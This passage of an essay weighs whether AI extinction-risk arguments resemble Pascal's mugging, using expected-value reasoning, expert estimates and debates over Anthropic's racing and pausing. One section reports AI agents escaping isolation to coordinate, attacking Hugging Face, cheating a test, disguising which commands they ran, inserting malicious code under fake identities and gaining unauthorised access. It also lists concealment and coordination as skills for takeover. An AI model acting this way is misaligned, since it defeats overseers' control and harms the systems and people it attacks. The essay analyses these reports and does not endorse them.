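| A worldwide programme | 10% | 1 in 100 | 8.2 million | 10²⁴ |
| One research project | 10% | 1 in a million | 820 | 10²⁰ |
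| A very long shot | 10% | 1 in 10¹⁵ | less than a millionth | 10¹¹ |

All three rows have the same 10% probability of extinction. The worldwide programme looks worthwhile even if we ignore the distant future. Only the very long shot, which needs the 10³⁰ future lives to look worthwhile, resembles Pascal's mugging.

**The probability of extinction.** A 10% chance is about the chance of rolling a total of nine with two dice, and 1% is slightly more than the chance of tossing seven heads in a row. People reason about probabilities like these all the time. Some senior staff in the AI industry give figures in this range for the chance that AI will kill everyone, and few other industries have senior staff who give similar figures for their own products. If these estimates are even roughly right, the probability of extinction is not Pascalian, and uncertainty about it is a poor reason for doing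 nothing. Governments had good reason to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer before anyone knew exactly how bad the damage would be.

The probability that one project makes a difference is much smaller, but people in safety work often act on small probabilities, and hardly anyone calls them victims of Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail roughly once in 400,000 hours of flight, and the chance that an engine failure will bring down any particular flight is less than one in a million, but pilots still practise landing with one engine. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to end civilisation, though the chance of such an impact is probably no more than one in a million per century. Voting can also be worthwhile in a close election with 10 million voters, where one vote might have a chance of between one in a million and one in 10 million of deciding the result, because the result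 affects millions of people.

How well evidence supports a probability may matter more than its size. If astronomers could show from their surveys that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, it would be reasonable to use that figure in an ordinary calculation. A guess of one in a million based on no evidence could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

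By this standard, *r* is the weakest number in the argument. Nobody can count the extinctions that AI safety research has prevented the way airlines can count engine failures. *r* would also be negative for a project that backfired.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, shows that even a small *r* would be enough. Jacob Tsimerman had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and had founded an institute for mathematicians who wanted to do the same. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, but he joined the institute's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

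That sum takes 0.1% of the world's population, so it assumes that the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians removed 0.1% of a 10% risk, the expected number of lives saved would be 820,000. Either is a lot to expect of one profession, and Gowers offers no evidence that mathematicians could do it. But a much smaller effect would still be worth having. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, $1 million saves 200 people. To do as well for people alive now, a $1 million AI project would have to reduce the probability of extinction by about 1 in 41 million. That sounds Pascalian, but at the same rate of return, $10 billion would have to reduce the probability by about 0.024 percentage points, which doesn't sound Pascalian.

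The difference comes from how we divide the risk, as with the dam that could burst at any of a million points. Ten thousand projects that each removed a millionth of the risk would together remove 1% of it. This defence works only if small efforts add up, as votes do. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that research could make any difference, 10,000 projects would be hardly better than one, just as paying every mugger on Earth achieves nothing if none of them has magic powers. Such extreme pessimism about research would need a separate argument.

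**The probability of an astronomically large future.** Evans's remark about billions of imaginary people is aimed at *F*. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, separates *F* from the chance of disaster with a standard formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He says the exposure to AI is at most all human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out.

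Some people who work on AI risk think that future galaxies matter far more than anyone alive today. On that view, a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh almost any other good cause, and a critic can fairly compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager even if extinction is quite likely. A high risk of extinction makes the comparison more apt, because it makes the vast future less probable.

How much the risk of extinction reduces the probability of a vast future depends on how long the danger lasts. If the only risk is a 50% chance of extinction this century, that probability is at worst halved, which hardly matters when *F* is 10³⁰. But suppose the risk is 10% in every century. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is then 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and humanity survives only nine more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that average to ten. If each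 century's population is about the size of today's, the benefit is a few times *N* at most, not 10³⁰ lives. The argument from the vast future therefore requires the danger to be temporary, with the risk falling almost to zero if we get through it.

The argument based on the danger to people alive now doesn't depend on this assumption. A parent can worry that AI will kill her children whatever she thinks about other galaxies.

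### Current estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, 2026). The next month Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026).

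A table in Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) lists figures from other well-known people, ranging from 10–25% (Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic) to over 95% (Yudkowsky). Not everyone gives a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

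Some prominent researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, though he thinks AI already does harm and poses many real risks.

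Surveys give lower figures than Hubinger or Irving. In May and June 2026, a panel surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI directly kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Extinction is a more extreme outcome, so its probability should be lower still. Three months later, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute published answers to a similar question from four leading AI models.

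| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Hubinger's figure for extinction within ten years is thus several times the median expert's figure for a smaller disaster by 2050.

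The lowest estimates tend to come from *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. In the institute's 2022 tournament, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. The superforecasters' figure more than quadrupled when they assumed that human-level AI, or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after their discussions.

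Past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on 38 questions. Benjamin Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most over 18 months, and AI experts somewhat less. This is a reason to give more weight to the row for rapid progress, but predicting how fast AI improves is different from predicting whether it kills anyone.

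Even the sceptical group's 0.12% is more than a billion times Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion. If 0.12% were the chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths among people alive now would be about 10 million. But LeCun, who has no concerns at all, may think the probability is negligible.

### What the estimates rest on

There are no past AI extinctions to count, so the estimates rest on arguments about what future systems will be able to do and whether people will be able to control them. According to a summary of his essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks a system would need just four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning with other agents. He says these are very close to the skills that AI companies deliberately train.

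Events in 2026 gave some evidence of all four. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to send one another messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to Moody, it found over 70,000 messages and files from less than a week on one message board. The agents were looking for a general way to cheat on the test. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The newsletter Platformer reports that METR found a handful of cases in which agents considered alerting a human, and none in which they did.

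Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win the maintainer's approval. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, as Newport notes in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, a sceptical account of the summer's news.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thought the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the milder cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover by AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained the attack more simply to Scientific American, saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In her view, developers had built these agents to find security flaws and put them in poorly secured environments, and the agents found shortcuts, as machine-learning systems have long done.

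Mitchell's explanation of the cause seems right, but it isn't very reassuring, because a more capable system that took an unwanted shortcut could do more damage. Still, the incidents killed no one, and they are far from showing that AI could kill everyone. Suppose they were twice as likely to happen in a world where AI will cause extinction as in one where it won't. By Bayes' theorem, someone who began with a credence of 10% in extinction should now have about 18%, and someone who began with 0.1% should have about 0.2%. Both should be more worried, but they would still disagree almost as much as before.

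In October 2026 METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough yet. That is compatible with Hubinger's 10%, which covers the systems of the next ten years. But it means his figure depends on two predictions, that AI will become much more capable and that safeguards will fail when it does. The first looks quite likely after the past two years, and most of the disagreement is about the second.

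### Whether 10% can be an invented number

Shendruk calls figures like Hubinger's "a hunch with a percent sign". She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She adds that averaging many hunches gives only another hunch. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold points out that epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study during the COVID pandemic, whereas there is nothing comparable for extinction by AI. He doesn't object to warning people, but thinks that giving a number implies evidence that doesn't exist.

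Price replies to this kind of objection that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks often have to turn expert opinion into rough probabilities. He says the two cases differ in degree, but the difference is large, because the engineers had designed the part that failed, while nobody has yet built the systems that Hubinger fears.

Some of the figures do look weakly supported. Irving says that he is "not claiming precision" and that his 50% reflects how many fundamental debates remain unresolved. But unresolved debates don't by themselves make a probability 50%, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't give it even odds. Suppose there are three independent debates, each equally likely to go either way. The probability that humanity dies is 12.5% if all three must turn out badly, and 87.5% if one bad answer is enough.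 To arrive at 50%, Irving needs a view about how the answers together determine whether humanity survives.

People may also give the figure of 10% partly because others have. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested it in 2020 for the next hundred years, and Häggström says his own estimate is in the same range. The documents for the 2022 tournament also mentioned Ord's figure, and one participant suspected that others had treated it as the most pessimistic answer they could respectably give. Several estimates of 10% are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates.

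A stated probability of 10% can be invented. A mugger could also say there was a 10% chance he would carry out his threat, and this would give Pascal no reason to think the threat more likely. A large stated probability can even disguise a Pascalian argument. If people hear that there is a 50% chance of extinction, don't believe it, and donate anyway because the stakes are so high, they are reasoning like Bostrom's Pascal.

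But discounting an invented number doesn't usually produce a tiny one. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 100 chance that Hubinger's 10% is about right, and that otherwise there is no risk. Your credence in extinction should then be 0.1%, which is Gowers's figure and implies over eight million expected deaths. To get below one in a trillion, you would have to put the chance that Hubinger is right at less than 1 in 100 billion. Hardly anyone could justify that much confidence about a technology that has surprised most forecasters, and a lack of data doesn't justify it either.

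A critic could instead refuse to give a single number and say that the probability lies somewhere between zero and 50%. This is an imprecise credence, like the one the unbeliever used to resist Pascal's argument, and under the permissive rule the critic may ignore AI risk. The cautious rule, which compares worst cases, can favor taking precautions. The worst case for doing nothing is a 50% chance that everyone dies. The worst case for taking precautions is somewhat better, provided that they might help, have only small downsides, and can't cause the disaster themselves.

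## Whether efforts to reduce AI risk could equally increase it

A precaution against an AI disaster could instead cause one, for example by giving a more reckless developer the lead. It could also delay medical advances that would have saved as many lives. These possibilities correspond to the anti-Christian god in Pascal's wager, because they attach equally large stakes to the opposite choice. As with rival gods, the decision depends on *p* − *q*, where *p* is now the probability that the precaution helps and *q* the probability that it backfires.

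### As the odds approach even

Suppose a project has a 0.6 probability of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 0.4 probability of raising it by one point. The expected reduction is

(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 1) = 0.2 percentage points

With 8.2 billion people alive, this saves 16.4 million lives in expectation. The table shows what happens as the odds approach even.

| Probability that it helps | Probability that it backfires | Expected lives saved |
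|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 16.4 million |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.64 million |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 164,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | −1.64 million |

If the project costs $1 billion, the same money could save 200,000 people through a charity that saves a life for $5,000. The project does better only if *p* exceeds *q* by about 0.0024, so the project in the third row does worse than the charity. Nobody can judge odds that finely, but someone who is fairly confident that the odds are 60–40 doesn't need to. The required difference is also billions of times larger than the 5 × 10⁻¹³ that was enough to decide between the gods. If we add a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10³⁰ future lives, it shrinks to 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and the decision becomes as sensitive to tiny differences in probability as Pascal's.

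The sizes of the two effects also matter. If the project would raise the risk by two points when it backfires, the expected effect at 60–40 odds is an increase of 0.2 points.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total effects are good or bad. The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 with a story about a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. If she was a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, the bandit's mercy led to millions of deaths. Most of what we do probably affects who is born later, so most acts could have consequences like this.

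Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many such cases are harmless. Helping someone across a road might lead to the birth of a tyrant in a thousand years, but so might leaving them on the kerb, and any reason to expect this from one act is an equally good reason to expect it from the other. She calls this *simple cluelessness*, and thinks we may treat the two chances as equal. In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reasons to expect an act to do good overall, others to expect it to do harm, and no clear way to weigh them. Giving out malaria nets, for instance, saves children but also changes the size of the population, which could be good or bad for later generations.

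A donation to AI safety research changes which strangers meet, but we can ignore effects of this first kind. People who say that safety work backfires usually give reasons, and so do those who disagree, so most of these disputes involve complex cluelessness. Greaves suggests that imprecise credences may suit such cases. If all you can say is that the one-point project's probability of helping lies between 0.4 and 0.7, its expected effect ranges from 16.4 million lives lost to 32.8 million saved. Under the permissive rule, you may support it or not.

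### Companies that build what they warn about

Anthropic warns that AI could escape human control, and also builds some of the most capable models. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build AI that improves itself, while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also object that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

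More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week. They include Huw Price, who proposed aviation as a safety standard for AI, and Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. They also include Gary Marcus, who tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. These people disagree too much about the danger for all of them to have signed because they think Anthropic makes extinction more likely. To know whether it does, we would also need an estimate of how fast other companies would have moved if Anthropic had never existed, which the statement doesn't give.

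Dario Amodei answers that Anthropic lowers the risk from the whole industry by starting a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits a tension, because this works best for the leading company but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

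The evidence for the race to the top is mostly his own account of what rivals did, though outside reviewers provide a little more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with more outside testers. Competition over safety could have led OpenAI to do this, but it might have done so anyway. The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and then gradually reversed those bans, so companies may also copy each other in loosening restrictions.

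Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described its reasoning differently. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he says the company's leaders "believe no one else will act responsibly", so they have to build the technology themselves. But any company can make this argument, much as an imam could use Pascal's wager to argue for Islam. If five companies each think that only they can be trusted, at least four of them are wrong, but all five will race.

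None of this settles whether Anthropic has raised or lowered the risk. The question is a clear case of complex cluelessness, because the company has plausibly both spread good practices and sped up its rivals, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Staying or leaving

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks the people who care most about safety should stop working for frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) grants that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he says safety teams aren't slowing the AI race enough, and he rejects the argument that one's own company or country must win it. He thinks no company or country is prepared to build AI safely.

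His advice could backfire if the companies replaced careful people with less careful ones and carried on at the same speed. But people who leave can work on safety elsewhere and speak more freely. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he is joining METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He also says Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his own sooner, so one departure can encourage others to speak.

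Like Amodei, Bengio has an interest in the answer. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, which wants to hire the people he is addressing. His argument may still be right for some employees, but it can't be right for all of them, because someone who could stop a dangerous release has a better reason to stay than someone whose warnings have no effect.

### Safety research that makes models easier to sell

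In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They hoped the method would help make powerful systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The method then helped make ChatGPT a useful product, and revenue from successful products funds the development of more capable models.

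Companies would probably have found a way to make models follow instructions even without safety researchers, since customers wanted it, so it is hard to say how much sooner this research brought ChatGPT. Bengio, by contrast, describes a conflict between safety efforts and the companies' goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, companies have a motive to favour the safety research that helps them ship, which is also the kind most likely to hasten deployment.

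However, earlier deployment isn't always more dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models a developer who repeatedly tests a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) before launching it. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe. Without improvements between tests, a system with an 80% risk passes three in a row 0.8% of the time, while one with a 5% risk does so 86% of the time. Developers with these tests can launch safe systems sooner and hold dangerous ones back.

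Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge act on the results. If they do, the case for testing as a way to lower the risk is stronger than the case for a method that makes models more helpful.

### Pauses and less careful rivals

A pause gives researchers more time, but it may also let someone else take the lead. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a pause would cut this to 8%. Let *h* be the probability that the pause hands the lead to a rival with a 15% chance of causing one. With the pause, the risk is

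(1 − *h*) × 8% + *h* × 15%

This is below 10% when *h* is less than 2/7, or about 29%. In a second case, the rival is no more dangerous than the careful developer was before the pause, and the pause helps unless the developer is certain to lose the lead. Bengio's view that nobody is ready to build AI safely is close to this second case. Amodei's view is closer to the first, since he calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

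Amodei wants to slow AI development. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the same precaution can be nearly useless at one time and valuable three years later.

At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and that it wants other companies to do the same. Anthropic's share price rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence against the idea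 that investors will punish any company that slows down.

The delay is probably too short to give anyone else the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. But in Lifland's model, keeping to the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation would gain about two months.

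Lifland and Amodei disagree about what else is necessary. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this sort of optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. So both accept that a long pause by one country could backfire, and they disagree mainly about whether an agreement could prevent it.

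### Lives lost by waiting

A precaution can also do harm without raising the risk of extinction at all. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if

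(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to a third.

Few people would accept a 96% chance of dying today for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. The calculation values every extra year equally, as Pascal did when he handed over his wallet. On the bounded scale *y* / (*y* + 100), 40 years are worth 0.286 and 1,400 years are worth 0.933, so the highest acceptable risk of death drops to about 69%. Bostrom makes a similar adjustment in a later model and finds that it favours somewhat longer delays.

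He also considers the case where safety improves over time. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. He favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly, because researchers could learn most from the actual system. But he warns that badly managed pauses could do more harm than good.

Critics object to the values behind the model as well as the numbers. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The model counts only people alive now, not those who would never be born if humanity died out. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that finding the best timing overall would require considering other factors too.

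Even on his terms, a delay can be worthwhile. If superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 82 million people alive now, so the delay would have to lower the risk by at least 0.76 points to make up for those deaths. New treatments would take time to reach everyone, which makes the necessary reduction smaller.

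Cluelessness is less of a problem here than it was with Anthropic. Waiting means more deaths if the medicine would work, and it gives safety researchers time. The dispute is mostly about how large these effects are, although nobody knows how much risk a year of research would remove.

### The Pascalian case for haste

Pascal's form of argument can support building AI as easily as refusing to build it. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, by the philosopher Derek Leben (2020), first uses it against AI. If there is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity, and this would be an infinite loss, no finite benefit can justify the risk. Leben then considers a second catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it never built an AI that could have saved it. He argues that if both are plausible, the infinite losses cancel out and only the finite benefits of AI remain, such as an end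 to poverty and disease, so we should build it.

This repeats the mistake about rival gods. By Pascal's rules, both choices have an expected utility of −∞, so finite benefits can't break the tie. If the losses were finite, the benefits could affect the choice, but so would the probabilities. If building AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and not building it has a 1% chance, the expected number of deaths among people alive now is 738 million higher if we build it. The risk of catastrophe without AI is also a reason to build it eventually, though not necessarily to hurry.

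A more direct argument for haste is that every year of waiting loses part of a vast future. Suppose humanity could have 10³⁰ descendants, spread evenly over the next billion years. A year's delay would then mean 10²¹ fewer lives, but lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10²⁸ in expectation, enough to justify waiting ten million years. Bostrom made essentially this point in a 2003 paper, arguing that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk.

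The argument for haste fails only if waiting lowers the risk. Here a year's delay would have to lower it by at least one part in a billion, and nobody could detect an effect that small. So people on either side who think the vast future settles whether to delay still have to show whether a delay would raise or lower the risk.

### Finding out which way an effect goes

Anyone who argues that a precaution increases AI risk is also suggesting a way to reduce that risk. If companies like Anthropic speed up the race, discouraging people from funding or joining them should help, which is roughly what Bengio and the organisers of the November statement are trying to do. Their criticisms don't support doing nothing. To defend that, a critic would have to argue that the evidence is balanced between every precaution and its opposite, or too hard to weigh.

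That is harder to argue about AI than about gods, because people can investigate. Suppose researchers study the one-point project before anyone starts it, and their study has an 80% chance of being right about whether it would help or backfire. If it would help (probability 0.6), the study approves it 80% of the time, and if it would backfire (probability 0.4), the study wrongly approves it 20% of the time. Going ahead only with the study's approval gives an expected reduction of

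(0.6 × 0.8) − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.4 percentage points

which is twice as much as going ahead without it. No study could check whether sceptics or Christians do better after death.

Some disputes about AI can be checked this way. Researchers could record whether other companies follow Anthropic's delay, ignore it or speed up to take advantage. They could also compare when companies adopted each safety practice and count how often a failed test stopped a release. These observations would be evidence of whether a precaution works as its supporters expect, but they can't measure the risk of extinction. A rival might copy the 14-day wait and race harder in some other way.

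It will therefore remain uncertain whether many particular acts reduce AI risk or increase it. A safety researcher who has read both Bengio and Amodei could reasonably put the probability that leaving her company would help anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, in which case the permissive rule allows her to stay or leave. She may still have good evidence that a test she is working on would catch dangerous models, and that her company would hold back a model that failed it.

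## Whether concern about AI risk spreads because of the stakes it claims

Most people who hear that AI could kill everyone cannot test a model themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust the people warning them. The exploitation objection gives them a reason for suspicion, since it is very easy to claim that something vast is at stake. Critics say this explains the alarm about AI, because warnings of extinction win attention, money and favourable laws through the size of the claim, whatever the evidence for it.

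### Donors, investors and regulators

An early target was the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that depended on donations. Szabo's complaint about Pascal's scams was partly about money. He wrote that thinking up a half-plausible catastrophe doesn't oblige sceptics either to refute it or to pay large sums to prevent it.

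In the 2012 discussion of Szabo's post, a defender of the institute called this a "terrible misrepresentation", because its staff had explicitly rejected appeals to tiny probabilities and argued that the danger was quite probable. Critics replied that the institute's work would also have to be likely to avert the danger. On this view, a donor should consider only how much the chance of disaster would differ if the institute had a lot of money rather than a little. Another defender said that nobody else was working on the problem, which one critic took as a further reason to doubt that it was worth working on.

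That last doubt looks weaker now that governments, universities and AI companies all study the problem. It is still reasonable to ask what a donation changes. The staff's position answers the charge that they argued like Pascal's mugger, but it doesn't show why donors gave. Some may have thought the danger very improbable and given anyway because of the stakes.

By 2026, critics had turned this suspicion on the AI companies. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a June essay for the New York Times, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that cars were too important to slow down. He suggests that AI companies talk this way to make their technology look powerful before they sell shares, or to attract engineers who already believe in the danger. He also cites the investor David Sacks, who accused Anthropic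 of using fear to get regulations that would hold back smaller competitors.

The philosopher Michael LaBossiere, in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026), points out that talk of extinction is good marketing, because a product powerful enough to kill everyone can presumably also replace a workforce. He suggests that it might also distract people from privacy violations and other harms that AI companies already cause, or help the companies win defence contracts. Benthall notes that the alarm returned just as the companies were preparing to sell shares, though he grants that the concern is much older and motivated many of their founders. The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because AI agents were breaking into real systems in the same months.

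Newport thinks no reasonable company would talk about its products like this, but his essay gives a partial counterexample. He says the American biotech industry grew worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s and lobbied Congress for limits. His real objection is that AI companies keep building. He argues that if they believe their warnings, they should stop at once, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich their shareholders. Amodei would answer that a careful company can reduce the danger by taking part. They are arguing about how the companies should behave, and AI could be dangerous whichever of them is right.

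The suspicion about regulation is easier to check. A reader of Newport's blog doubted that new rules would protect the big companies much, since the cost of computing power already keeps most rivals out. Another replied that a start-up can buy computing power more easily than it can build a specialised legal department. Whether a law protects big companies depends on how it is written. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep small rivals out. Sacks would have a stronger case if Anthropic had pressed for the same duties on companies of every size.

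Warnings can also cost a company money. In April Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit software flaws. Newport says a cynic could call this a publicity stunt. But when Anthropic later released versions of the model, the US government put them on an export-control list, and the company had to disable access for a time.

In September Newport offered a different explanation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because of a nearly religious belief in superintelligence, and describes them as "acting outside market interest". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier account, though a warning about a product could help to sell shares even if the product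 earned nothing. Critics who explain some warnings by greed and the rest by ideology can explain anything the companies say, so they need independent evidence for each motive.

### People who lose by warning

People who resign are harder to accuse of marketing. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September after four months there. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

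Coxon did gain attention, and his post had 169 million views within five days. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, puts this at 28 times the views of Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI. Leike had complained that safety was losing out to new products, while Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. So the larger claim did spread further, as the objection predicts. But Coxon wrote after the summer's break-ins, and his colleagues backed him up. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Comparing two posts can't show how much of the difference in views came from the stakes.

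Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon didn't tell people what they were supposed to do. That is a fair criticism, but the omission also makes Coxon a poor match for Pascal's mugger, who always demands something from his victim. Coxon wanted the companies to slow down, and he didn't ask his readers for money.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterwards. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, so many of his shares had probably vested, and he may have given up less than Coxon did.

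Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. (OpenAI later said that former employees could keep such shares.) If companies wanted to spread alarm, we might expect them to encourage employees who write about the danger. Kokotajlo's account is two years old and covers one company, but it counts against the idea that AI companies welcome every warning.

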